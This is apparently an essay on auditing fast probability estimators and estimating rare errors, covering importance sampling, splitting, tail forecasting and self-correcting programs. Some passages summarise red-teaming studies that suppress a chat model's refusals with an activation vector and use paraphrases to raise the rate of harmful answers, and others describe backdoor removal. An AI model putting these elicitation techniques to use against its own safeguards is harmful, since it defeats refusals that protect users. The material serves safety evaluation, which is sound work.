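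### When the predictions are confidently wrong

Using a model to choose which queries to check can give worse results than choosing them uniformly at random. The usual approach, developed in *Active Statistical Inference* (2024), is to check the cases where a predictive model is least certain. This works if the model's uncertainty matches its errors. In one example in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025), this approach produced a much larger standard deviation than uniform sampling. The paper proposes a more robust rule.

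*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that chooses one case at a time to label and can update its predictions after every label. On seven datasets where the intervals were reliable, the method was more efficient than uniform sampling on five and less efficient on two. On three of the seven, it was less efficient when it updated its predictions than when it kept them frozen. An auditor may update a predictor of the estimator's errors during an audit, since this only changes which queries are checked later, but the estimator itself has to stay frozen.

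The eighth dataset had 142,404 credit card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. With labels for 2.5% of the transactions, intervals designed to contain the correct fraud rate in 95% of runs did so in 65%. The figures were 82% and 63% for two other methods that used the model to choose transactions, and 92% for uniform sampling, with or without predictions.

The model had given 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%. Wu and colleagues suspect that these frauds explain much of the problem. Their method spreads half of the sampling probability evenly over all transactions and directs the rest to uncertain ones, so a fraud that the model confidently misjudged could have as little as half the chance of being checked that it would have under uniform sampling. If all 39 had half the chance, about 61% of runs would include none of them, compared with 37% under uniform sampling. Runs without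 any of these frauds tend to underestimate both the fraud rate and the uncertainty, because they lack the few large weights that would have widened the interval.

In an audit of a good estimator, much as in this dataset, errors are rare and the dangerous ones show no warning sign. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* also warns that errors in financial and election audits are usually zero or small but can be large, so standard approximations can be very inaccurate.

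The betting intervals of Shekhar and colleagues remain valid under any sampling rule, even when there are few errors. But a query that is unlikely to be drawn could carry a very large weight, so the auditor has to place small bets and the interval narrows slowly. Shekhar and colleagues recommend sampling by predicted error only if the predictions are known to be within a fixed percentage of the correct values. Otherwise, they recommend sampling by stake and using the predictions only as a correction.

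### How life insurers check fast models

Life insurers have faced a similar problem for years. Under European rules called Solvency II, an insurer that doesn't use the standard formula has to calculate how much it could lose over the coming year and hold enough capital to cover all but the worst 0.5% of outcomes. Calculating the losses directly would take several hundred thousand simulations of the company's cash flows, more than most insurers can run, so they fit a fast approximation called a proxy model.

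Krah, Nikolić and Korn describe the process in *Machine Learning in Least-Squares Monte Carlo Proxy Modeling of Life Insurance Companies* (2019), using lightly disguised data from a real insurer. They fitted proxy models to 25,000 scenarios that combined 15 risk factors, such as interest rates and mortality, with only two simulations per scenario. The results for single scenarios were very noisy, but the fit averaged out much of the noise. They then checked the proxies on 51 other scenarios, with 1,000 simulations each, so checking took about as much computation as fitting.

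The insurer aimed some of its checks at the scenarios that mattered most. Of the 51 scenarios, 26 were spread evenly over the range of the fitting data, 16 changed a single risk factor, and nine (18%) had been close to the capital threshold in the previous year's calculations. An error in that narrow range of outcomes would directly change the required capital.

Choosing scenarios this way is good for finding faults but gives no bound on the error rate. Even 51 clean checks on randomly chosen scenarios would only have shown that the error rate was below 5.7%.

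Krah and colleagues also ran a benchmark that takes too much computation for an insurer to run routinely. It covered the 1,638 scenarios with the highest losses, about 5% of the total, with 4,000 simulations each. They looked separately at the 129 scenarios closest to the capital threshold. One proxy overestimated the company's liabilities in 89% of the high-loss scenarios but in only 56% of those near the threshold. With checks near the threshold alone, the proxy would have appeared to have almost no bias. Such checks may be enough for setting the capital requirement, but not for using the same proxy to study more extreme losses.

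One weakness of the benchmark is that Krah and colleagues used a proxy model to choose its scenarios. They ranked all the scenarios by the losses that a standard proxy predicted and ran full simulations for the top 5%. A scenario whose loss the proxy badly underestimated could have ranked too low to be included. They justify the shortcut by noting that full simulations produce a very similar ranking. They also left out 14 scenarios that were far outside the range of the fitting data, where a proxy is least reliable.

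A guardrail's auditor could copy the insurers and run extra checks on estimates close to the threshold, where a small error changes the decision. With a 1% limit on the chance of harm, these might be estimates between 0.5% and 2%. But the extra checks would miss the error from the earlier example, where the estimate was 0.1% and the posterior probability was 5.1%. Severe underestimates are far below the threshold, so some checks have to go there too.

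### Searching for failures

An auditor who only wants to find an error, not to estimate how common errors are, can search for one. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* on two kinds of simulated AI agents, one driving a car and one keeping a humanoid body standing. The trained humanoid agent fell in about one episode in 110,000, which is too few failures for a network to learn which starting positions are dangerous.

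They used failures from earlier in the agent's training, when it failed much more often, to train a network to predict which starting conditions were risky. The search then generated many random starting conditions, ran the final agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
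| Episodes to find a failure, search | 5 | 33 |
| Median reduction | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, weighted sampling | 750 | 15,000 |

The first three rows are medians over five agents. The last two give the number of episodes needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence. To estimate that rate, Uesato and colleagues drew starting conditions in proportion to the square root of predicted risk and corrected the estimate with inverse-probability weights.

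Random testing also made it hard to choose between agents, because 36 of the 50 versions of the humanoid agent never failed in random tests. Weighted sampling quickly identified the weak ones and led to a choice that was more than three times as reliable.

A simpler search, which repeated the starting conditions that had caused failures during training, often worked well too. It found no failures for one agent, because that agent had learned to handle those cases without becoming safe in general.

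The main assumption is that the final agent fails in ways similar to the weaker ones. To use the method on an amortized estimator, an auditor could compare early versions of the network with stored reference answers, train a second network to predict where they deviate, and search there. This might find a topic that the estimator learned slowly, but it would not find a theory missing from every stored reference answer.

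A search that finds no errors is also hard to interpret. If the auditor checks the 1,000 queries with the highest predicted risk and finds no errors, they learn almost nothing about the other 999,000, since none of those could have been checked. Adding some random checks restores a bound on the overall error rate. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random testing alongside their method, which at worst doubles the computation.

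### Before or after the answer is used

The auditor can check an estimator before release, or check individual answers before or after anyone acts on them. Failure search should mostly happen before release, when an error harms nobody and the auditor can try any query. Insurers also validate their proxy models before using them. But before release the auditor has to guess which queries will come up, so a bound on the error rate applies only to that guessed mix of queries.

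For an irreversible decision, the check has to come before the action. If the million queries arrive over a year, about two of the 100 important ones come up each week, and checking each one delays the decision by two minutes. Checking all 100 takes three hours and twenty minutes of computing, and if two of the estimates are wrong, it prevents a loss of $2 million. If the same checks ran a day later, they would find both errors too late to prevent the first loss, and the second could be prevented only if the errors shared a cause and the auditor fixed it after finding the first.

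Checks after the action work well for the other 900 runs because they delay nothing and cover the queries people actually ask. The random draw still has to come after the answer, for the reason given in the discussion of coordinated errors. A network that recognizes important queries might predict that they will be checked, but this makes no difference if the auditor checks all of them before anyone acts.

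People may also use an answer for something more important than the original question. For example, an employee might ask a question with $5 at stake, and a colleague might later base an irreversible decision on the answer. Checking queries only as they arrive would miss this, but requiring a reference answer before any irreversible action would catch it, provided that the system records which estimates each action relies on.

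### Who decides what is important?

All of these methods depend on assigning the right stake to each query. Suppose the auditor recognizes only 90 of the 100 irreversible decisions and labels the other ten as $5 queries. Under the plan that samples in proportion to stake, each of the ten has about a 0.05% chance of being checked, roughly half its chance under uniform sampling. The reported bound of about $33,000 also leaves out the $10 million at risk in those ten decisions.

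The problem is worse if the estimator being audited supplies the labels. A guardrail might label a query high-stakes when its estimated chance of harm exceeds 1%. If the estimator misses a harmful theory and returns 0.1% instead of 5.1%, the query won't be labeled high-stakes. If the chance of a check were proportional to the estimate, the same error would make a check 51 times less likely. The insurance benchmark has a milder form of this weakness, because it relied on a proxy model to find the scenarios with the highest losses.

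A label is more trustworthy if it doesn't depend on an estimated probability. A written rule could count an action as high-stakes if it moves more than a set amount of money, can't be reversed, or gives a system new access to servers or laboratory equipment. Such a rule is crude, but it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the estimator. It can also be too broad and still be useful. If it flags 500 queries to include the 100 important ones, the auditor has 500 runs left for the unflagged queries, and the bound on their error rate rises from 0.33% to 0.60%. People who send queries shouldn't choose the labels, because they get faster answers by calling everything routine.

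Random checks of the labels can miss rare errors, just as random checks of the answers can. If people review 3,000 random queries and find none mislabeled, up to 0.1% of the million queries, or 1,000, could still have the wrong label. Starting from the actions is more effective. A bank records every large transfer and a laboratory records every order it places, so the auditor can trace each irreversible action back to the estimates behind it, however the queries were labeled.

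The auditor can also choose some of the checks without using the labels. Suppose each of the 900 draws is uniform with probability one half and in proportion to labeled stake otherwise. Let e be the share of queries with wrong answers and w the share of labeled stake on those queries. Each draw finds an error with probability (e + w)/2, so if all 900 draws find no errors, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that e + w is at most 0.66%. The bound on e holds even if every label is wrong. But each of the ten mislabeled decisions still has only about a 0.07% chance of being checked.

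## Can the rate of errors too rare to sample be estimated?

Targeted checks work only if the auditor can identify the dangerous queries in advance. Otherwise, the auditor has to check at random, and ruling out an error rate of one in a million would take about eleven years of computing.

Several research groups have tried to estimate such small rates from far fewer samples, a task that Wu and Hilton call low probability estimation. Most of this work estimates how often a language model produces a particular output, not how often a fast estimator disagrees with a slow reference. The methods can be much more efficient than random sampling, but each relies on assumptions about unsampled cases.

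### Sampling where the rare output is likely

Importance sampling can correct a posterior, and it can also estimate the probability of a rare event. Suppose a language model gives a certain output only if three particular words appear at three fixed places in its input, and each word independently has a 1% chance of appearing there. The output has a probability of one in a million. If a researcher draws inputs that have each word in place half the time, one draw in eight triggers the output. Each success gets a weight of (0.01/0.5)³ = 0.000008 to correct for the changed odds. In 800 draws the output occurs about 100 times, so the estimate is 100 × 0.000008/800, or one in a million, with a relative error of about 10%. Ordinary random sampling would need about 100 million draws for the same precision.

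In a real network, nobody knows beforehand which words matter. Wu and Hilton tested ways of finding out on three small transformers, the type of network used in current language models. The three had one, two and four layers. Each network read a short string of random tokens (words or pieces of words), computed a score called a logit for every possible next token, and output the token with the highest logit. For each of eight kinds of random input, such as hexadecimal digits or Spanish text, they chose up to 256 output tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They ran each network on 4.3 billion random inputs to get reference probabilities, but allowed each method only about 65,536 runs.

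Two of their methods use importance sampling. ITGIS handles one input position at a time and favors tokens that tend to raise the target's logit. MHIS takes a random walk through whole inputs and favors inputs with a high target logit, so it can also find tokens that raise the logit only in combination.

The other two methods, QLD and GLD, don't look for an input that triggers the target. Wu and Hilton call them activation extrapolation. Just before the network computes its logits, it represents the input as a list of 512 numbers called activations. QLD splits each list into the part along a direction important for the target and the remainder. It then combines each first part with every remainder, so 65,536 real lists yield 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target. If both parts contribute equally to the output, QLD needs only about √(1/p) samples to estimate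 a probability p, or about 32,000 for one in a billion. GLD, a simple baseline, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

The table shows the typical factor by which each method was wrong, calculated from the average squared error of the logarithm. The constant guess stands in for random sampling, which would return zero for nearly all of these tokens.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
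|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| ITGIS | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| QLD | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| GLD | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Best constant guess | 13 | 14 | 14 |

Importance sampling did better than the other methods, and MHIS did best on the largest network, where combinations of tokens probably matter more. But these results overstate how well the methods would work in an audit. Many estimates were exactly zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted to the reference probabilities, which an auditor who needed the estimates wouldn't have.

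As with posteriors, importance sampling misses inputs that its draws rarely include. If a second set of three words were just as likely and also triggered the output, the correct probability would be two in a million, but nearly every run of 800 draws would still return about one in a million. Wu and Hilton give a more extreme example, in which a model computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, but the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

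QLD needs no triggering input, but it assumes that the two parts of the activations are independent. When Wu and Hilton gave it many more samples, its accuracy levelled off below that of importance sampling, which they attribute to the independence assumption. They remain interested in activation extrapolation because it might work where search fails.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to larger models and complete answers. For each query, they estimated how often a chat model would answer harmfully if asked it repeatedly. To make harmful answers more common, they added a vector to the model's activations that made it less likely to refuse, then weighted each answer to correct for the change. Across 313 harmful requests and five models, estimates from 1,000 weighted answers generally agreed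 with those from 10,000 ordinary ones.

That comparison doesn't test the estimates for the rarest outputs, because Angell and colleagues left out queries where none of the 10,000 ordinary answers was harmful. The method also depends on a second AI model to judge which answers are harmful, whose mistakes affect both sides of the comparison.

### Splitting a tiny probability into larger ones

Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It needs a score that rises as a case gets closer to the event. For a probability of one in a million, it could go as follows.

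1. Draw a few thousand random cases and compute their scores.
2. Set a threshold that one case in ten exceeds, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are as many cases as before.
4. Change each copy with a series of small random MCMC moves, and reject any move that takes it below the threshold.
5. Set a higher threshold that one in ten of the new cases exceeds, and repeat until the threshold reaches the event itself.

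If this takes six stages, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001. In general, if A₁, A₂, … are the sets of cases above each threshold and A_K is the event, then:

P(A_K) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(A_K | A_{K−1})

This method needs fewer cases because no stage estimates a probability below 0.1. If the cases in each stage are independent, a stage with N cases has a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1N) = 9/N, and six stages add up to 54/N. A relative error of 10% therefore takes 5,400 cases per stage, or 32,400 in total, compared with 100 million for random sampling. The copies start out identical, so they need some moves to become independent. With 20 moves each, the total rises to about 650,000.

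Splitting could make some reference computations much faster. *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026) uses it to draw samples from a very low-probability part of a posterior. In the earlier example of a reference that takes a millisecond per sample, splitting would cut the time to check a posterior probability of one in a million from 28 hours to about 11 minutes.

The estimate's accuracy depends heavily on the score. Suppose one case in 100,000 belongs to a group that always ends in the event but has an ordinary score until the last stage. The correct probability is then about 11 in a million. A first stage of 5,400 cases has a 95% chance of containing none from this group, and the method would probably discard any that it did contain. If the small random moves can't reach the group either, most runs return about one in a million.

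*A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) notes that the efficiency of splitting also depends strongly on where the thresholds are placed.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) apply a related method while a language model is writing. They keep a fixed number of unfinished answers, each with a weight, and pause at intervals to group them by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. They copy answers in small, promising groups and remove some from crowded ones, keeping each group's total weight the same. They prove that the estimate is unbiased however the groups are chosen, and that poor grouping affects only its variance.

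An unbiased method can still give a misleading estimate. For example, a method that returns zero 99% of the time and 100 times the correct answer the other 1% is unbiased, but an auditor who runs it once will almost certainly get zero.

### Scoring estimates of very small probabilities

Comparing these methods requires a rule for how bad a wrong estimate is. The ordinary squared error is useless here, because confusing one in a billion with one in a million adds practically nothing to it. Wu and Hilton mainly used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the correct probability p to the estimate q:

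p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

Like the logarithmic rule used in training, it rewards honest estimates. It also penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. But it is infinite when the estimate is zero, so Wu and Hilton had to adjust the estimates first.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that stays finite:

p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to q

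The small constant ε limits the penalty for an estimate of zero. The exponent α determines how much more an underestimate costs than an overestimate. At α = 1.5 they cost about the same, and at α = 2 the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss apart from ε. With the values of ε that Parulekar and Liu used, these are the losses when the correct probability is one in a million:

| Estimate | Loss at α = 1.5 | Loss at α = 2 |
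|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 100 times too high | 16 | 3.6 |
| 100 times too low | 16 | 94 |
| Zero | About 1,100 | About 3 million |

The loss for an estimate of zero depends heavily on ε, so the size of a method's average loss means little if the method often returns zero.

### Splitting inside the network

Parulekar and Liu also developed an estimator, GA-AMLS, which applies splitting to a network's activations. It scores each set of activations by the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so the event occurs when the score reaches zero. The method starts with 2,000 sets of activations from real inputs. At each stage, it keeps the top 40%, copies them, and gives every copy 900 moves. Reaching a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 stages.

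The random moves need a formula for how probable any set of activations is. Parulekar and Liu use a distribution with heavy tails, which they fit to 65,536 real inputs. They tested GA-AMLS on the same networks and kinds of input as Wu and Hilton, without adjusting any method's estimates afterwards. The table gives average losses for the networks with one, two and four layers:

| Method | α = 1.5 (equal penalties) | α = 2 (underestimates cost more) |
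|---|---|---|
| GA-AMLS | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,550 |
| QLD | 67, 54, 47 | 8, 2,020, 857 |
| ITGIS | 225, 443, 707 | 83,800, 338,000, 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |

The earlier ranking is reversed. Without the adjustment, both importance sampling methods do far worse than QLD, because they often find no triggering input and return an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the original QLD code, which improved QLD's results.

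The best method depends on how underestimates and overestimates are penalized. GA-AMLS has the lowest loss when they are penalized equally, although it barely beats QLD on the two-layer network. QLD has the lowest loss on all three networks when underestimates are penalized more, because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice should depend on the use, and that a method that overestimates may be preferable for a cautious audit of catastrophic risks.

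However, an auditor can't count on QLD to overestimate. About 90% of its loss at α = 2 on the two-layer network comes from one kind of input, hexadecimal digits. A loss that large can only come from severe underestimates, since even an estimate a million times too high has a loss of only about 13.

GA-AMLS fails when its formula for the activations is wrong in the tails, the region that matters here and has the fewest real examples. Parulekar and Liu varied the formula on 12 target tokens with hexadecimal inputs. With their usual setting, one of the 12 estimates was at least a thousand times too low, compared with 11 when they used a bell curve. The 65,536 ordinary inputs don't guarantee that the chosen tail is heavy enough. GA-AMLS can also reach activations that no text would produce.

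The reference probabilities are uncertain too. An output with a probability of one in a billion occurs about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its reference probability has a relative error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu left out the least certain references, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every network at equal penalties, but it kept its lead when they gave the rarest outputs extra weight.

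All of this evidence comes from networks with at most four layers and single-token outputs. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not safety guarantees.

### Extrapolating from the ten worst queries

Jones and colleagues instead extrapolate from the pattern in the worst results seen so far. They begin with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. This gives more information than a single pass or fail, because a query that has produced no harmful answers may have a probability of one in a billion or a much more worrying one in 1,000.

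Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests how the highest of these probabilities should grow as the number of queries increases. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

For many distributions, once ψ is high enough, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ falls in a nearly straight line as ψ increases. One method fits this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extends it to larger numbers of queries.

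Suppose that in an evaluation with 1,000 queries, the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001 and the top 0.1% have one of at least 0.001. Between these two thresholds, −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, or by 25%. A straight line in ψ means that −ln p falls by another 25% with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. For 100,000 queries it is 6.9 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 3.9, so the developer would expect the worst query to produce a harmful answer about 2% of the time, twenty times as often as the worst of the 1,000.

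Jones and colleagues tested this with generated queries that asked how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 queries for each of 19 substances. In most tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because a single run of the model can compute it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the correct value.

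Across all settings, including evaluations with as few as 100 queries, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both numbers cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

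The forecast depends on the line staying straight beyond the last observation, and ten points provide little evidence that it does. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that forecasts are sensitive to which queries happen to be in the evaluation, and that the evaluation may be too small to show how the tail behaves. They also assume that later queries come from the same distribution as those in the evaluation.

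Small changes in wording can violate that second assumption. Angell and colleagues had another AI model write 25 harmless-looking paraphrases of each request. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B, a small chat model, rose from about one in 10 million to 28% with the worst paraphrase.

Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the chance that at least one of n new queries has a risk above a threshold τ. If a share F of the evaluation queries have a risk of at most τ, this chance is 1 − Fⁿ. With F = 99.9% and n = 1,000, it is 63%. The forecasts matched the results well, but the test was easy because they used about 2,300 queries to predict only about 5,400, and paraphrases of the same request could be in both groups.

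### Could an audit use these methods?

None of these language-model studies measures the gap between a fast probability estimate and a reference computation, so we can only infer how well the methods would work in an audit. The main obstacle is the amount of computation, because each case in an audit needs a reference run, whereas checking whether a case triggers the event in a small transformer is almost instant.

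At two minutes per run, the 65,536 runs that Wu and Hilton allowed each method would take three months. GA-AMLS evaluates its score about 41 million times to reach a probability of one in a billion, which would take 157 years at the same rate. Extrapolating from 1,000 random checks would take only 33 hours of runs, and the auditor may already have the results.

The auditor could use the log-odds gap between the estimator and the reference as the score, since a plain count of deviations leaves nothing to extrapolate. Noise in the reference is most likely to exaggerate the largest gaps, so the auditor should recompute the ten largest with more samples before fitting the line.

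Suppose 1% of the gaps in 1,000 checks exceed 0.5 and 0.1% exceed 1.0. If we extend this trend as a straight line on a log scale, the share falls by a factor of ten for every further 0.5, and a gap of 3.98, as in the example of the missing theory, should occur on about one query in a billion. But this forecast is based on ordinary approximation errors, which provide no information about an error with a different cause. If one query in 10,000 involves the missing theory, the forecast is about 90,000 times too low, and the 1,000 checks probably include no such query.

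Jones and colleagues reduced this problem by generating the queries for each substance from a single prompt, so they were fairly similar. A general-purpose predictor gets a much wider mix of queries.

Splitting and importance sampling would need a proxy that takes almost no computation and indicates where the estimator and the reference are likely to disagree. Candidates include a query's distance from the training data and the gap between two separately trained networks. The program could apply the proxy to millions of queries and run the reference only on the ones it selects. Liu and colleagues' result implies that a bad proxy need not bias the estimate, though it can still make the variance so large that the estimate is worthless.

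Engineers have a similar problem when each test of a design requires a long simulation. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) uses a fast approximation of the simulator, called a surrogate, to decide where to run the full simulation. It notes that in the usual procedure, the simulations used to train the surrogate can't be reused to estimate the failure probability. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports that surrogates often need many training simulations, and that engineers combine surrogates with sampling to correct possible bias in estimates of very small probabilities.

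In an audit, the amortized estimator is already a surrogate for the reference computation. The auditor needs a second surrogate to predict the estimator's errors, and has to train it on checks that contain few or no large errors.

Importance sampling also requires the probability of each query under the query distribution. Wu and Hilton could calculate this because they drew every token independently. No formula gives the probability that people will ask a particular question. Wu and Hilton suggest using a separate generative model to define the distribution, but the estimated error rate then applies to that model's queries, which may leave out unusual questions that people ask.

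Even a good proxy leaves most queries without a useful bound. Suppose it selects 0.01% of queries, and an auditor finds 50 errors in 1,000 reference runs on a random sample of them. The error rate in this group is then about 5%, which adds 5 in a million to the overall rate. Finding 50 of these errors by checking random queries from the whole set would take about ten million reference runs. But 1,000 clean checks outside the group would still allow an error rate of 0.3% there, which is 600 times what the group adds to the overall rate. If both networks behind the proxy lack the same theory, they agree on the queries where it matters, so those queries all fall outside the group.

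## Can random checks ever secure the answer to every query?

Random checks can do this for some functions. Suppose a simple formula gives a function's value at any point from its values at random points. You can then use a program that is right on most inputs to get the right answer on every input, with a tiny chance of failure each time. Computer scientists call such functions random self-reducible.

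### Recovering one answer from two random ones

The simplest case is a linear function, which satisfies f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b). Take f(x) = 37x, keeping only the last three digits of every number, and suppose a program gets it right on 99% of the 1,000 possible inputs. To find f(412), the user draws a random number r from 0 to 999, asks the program for f(412 + r) and f(r), and subtracts:

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

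With r = 873, the program receives 285 and 873 and returns 545 and 301. The difference is 244, which matches the last three digits of 37 × 412 = 15,244. The method is the same for numbers with hundreds of digits, where nobody could check every input.

Since r is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 numbers, so is x + r. Each of the two queries therefore has a 1% chance of getting a wrong answer, whatever x is, and the attempt fails at most 2% of the time. The user can make 11 attempts with a new r each time and take the majority answer. That answer can be wrong only if at least six attempts fail, which happens at most about 3 times in 100 million.

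That figure holds for each query, not just on average. Normally, if a program passes 299 random checks without an error, we can be 95% confident that it is wrong on fewer than 1% of inputs, but it could still be wrong on input 412. Here the same 299 checks also secure the answer for 412, apart from the 5% chance that a program wrong on 1% or more of inputs passes them all. Reducing that chance to one in 100 million takes 1,833 checks without an error.

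This also holds when the errors are deliberate. An attacker could corrupt the program's answer for 412, but the user asks about 412 itself only if r is 0 or 412. To make half of the user's attempts fail, the attacker would have to corrupt the answers for at least 25% of all inputs, and 11 random checks would find at least one of those errors 96% of the time.

But the program must not remember earlier queries. If it received 285 and then 873, it could subtract the second from the first, modulo 1000, and recover 412. A stateless program can't do this, and neither can two separate copies that receive one query each. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2024) describes the same trick as a way to protect privacy: a weak device can get help from two powerful ones without revealing its input to either, as long as the two don't communicate.

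### Testing a program without reference answers

*Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, 1993) pairs this kind of correction with a test that needs almost no reference answers. The user can choose how small a chance of failure to allow for both the test and the correction (Warmbrand, *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, 2003).

For a linear function, the test draws random numbers a and b and checks whether the program's answer for a + b equals the sum of its answers for a and b. A program wrong on 1% of inputs fails at most 3% of these tests, since each test uses three answers. Conversely, a program that rarely fails must agree with some linear function on nearly all inputs, though this is harder to prove.

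The program could still compute the wrong linear function, such as 38x instead of 37x, and pass every time. The tester therefore also checks, at random points, that increasing the input by 1 increases the answer by 37. This requires one known value, f(1) = 37, instead of hundreds of reference computations.

No such theorem backs the consistency tests for claims in ordinary language, which an estimator can pass and still be wrong.

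### Polynomials and the permanent

Richard Lipton extended the idea to polynomials in modular arithmetic. The user picks a random direction r and asks for the function's values at x + r, x + 2r and so on. Along this line, a polynomial of degree d in many variables becomes an ordinary polynomial in one variable, so d + 1 values determine it everywhere, including at x. For degree 2, the formula is:

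f(x) = 3f(x + r) − 3f(x + 2r) + f(x + 3r)

One such polynomial is the permanent, which can represent a probability. Suppose one ball lands in box A with probability 0.7 and in box B with probability 0.3, while another lands in them with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. The chance that each box gets exactly one ball is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54, which is the permanent of the table of four probabilities. In general, the permanent adds one product for each way of putting one ball in each box, and for 20 balls and 20 boxes there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. Computing it is as hard as counting the solutions of a logic puzzle, a problem that also arises in exact probabilistic inference.

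To recover the 0.54 from random queries, write the probabilities in tenths, as 7, 3, 4 and 6, and keep only remainders after division by 101. Then add one, two and three times a random table, here 20, 50, 90 and 5:

| Table sent to the program | Permanent, modulo 101 |
|---|---|
| 27, 53, 94, 11 | 27 |
| 47, 2, 83, 16 | 9 |
| 67, 52, 72, 21 | 0 |

The formula gives 3 × 27 − 3 × 9 + 0 = 54, or 0.54 after dividing by 100.

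Larger tables need more queries per attempt. With 20 balls, each attempt takes 21 queries, so a program that errs on 1% of inputs could spoil up to 21% of attempts. The majority answer over 51 attempts is then wrong at most about twice in a million. With 60 balls, each attempt takes 61 queries and up to 61% of attempts could fail, so the program has to be more accurate for a majority vote to be reliable.

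The same method applies to Bayesian networks. The probability of an observation is a sum of products of the network's conditional probabilities, so it is a polynomial in them, and a posterior is a ratio of two such polynomials. If a fast program computes these polynomials exactly on most inputs, a user could in principle secure its answer to every query.

An amortized estimator trained on realistic cases has never learned to handle numbers like 27, 53, 94 and 11, which don't describe the chances of any real balls. Auditing its ordinary traffic wouldn't reveal its accuracy on such tables. Its answers are also approximate, and the correction formula can magnify small errors. With 20 balls, the formula multiplies one of the answers by 352,716.

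### When the answers are only approximate

Erata and colleagues built a program that searches for correction formulas automatically. It found them for 43 of 80 mathematical functions using a fixed set of query types, and for 64 when a language model could propose new types. One was the first known formula of this kind for the sigmoid, the function that converts log-odds to a probability. In terms of odds, it amounts to:

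odds at x = (odds at x + r) / (odds at r)

In the toy model from the first section, the log-odds of "true" were 0.10. With r = 1, the program returns probabilities of 0.7503 and 0.7311, which correspond to odds of 3.004 and 2.718. Dividing the first odds by the second gives 1.105, which converts to a probability of 0.525, the correct value.

With r = 6, both probabilities are close to 1, and small errors matter much more. If the program returns 0.9988 instead of 0.9978 for x + r, the result is 0.667 instead of 0.525, so an error of 0.001 in one query becomes an error of 0.14 in the result. Log-odds also have no upper or lower limit, so no random r can make x + r equally likely to take any value.

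### Removing backdoors without finding them

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use random queries to remove backdoors, including undetectable ones, in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024). They compare this to washing hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. The defender needs a model that is accurate on average, which random checks can establish, and has to assume that the correct answers follow a known type of pattern. Beyond average accuracy, the defender doesn't have to assume anything about the model, however maliciously it was built.

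One of their defenses covers shallow decision trees with random yes-or-no inputs. If "yes" is 1 and "no" is −1, any function of the inputs is a weighted sum of products of inputs. For a tree that asks at most three questions, every weight is zero or at least 0.25 in size.

1. Check that the model is wrong on at most about 0.04% of inputs. An attacker who stays within this limit can shift each weight by at most a third of 0.25, or 0.083.
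2. Query the model to find every product with a weight above 0.125. A correct weight of 0.25 is still at least 0.167 in the model, and a correct weight of zero is at most 0.083, so the list is the same whatever the attacker did.
3. Estimate the weights on the list again from fresh, correctly labeled examples, and discard the model.

The accuracy requirement gets much stricter for deeper trees. Confirming it takes about 6,900 clean checks for three questions and about 1.8 million for seven.

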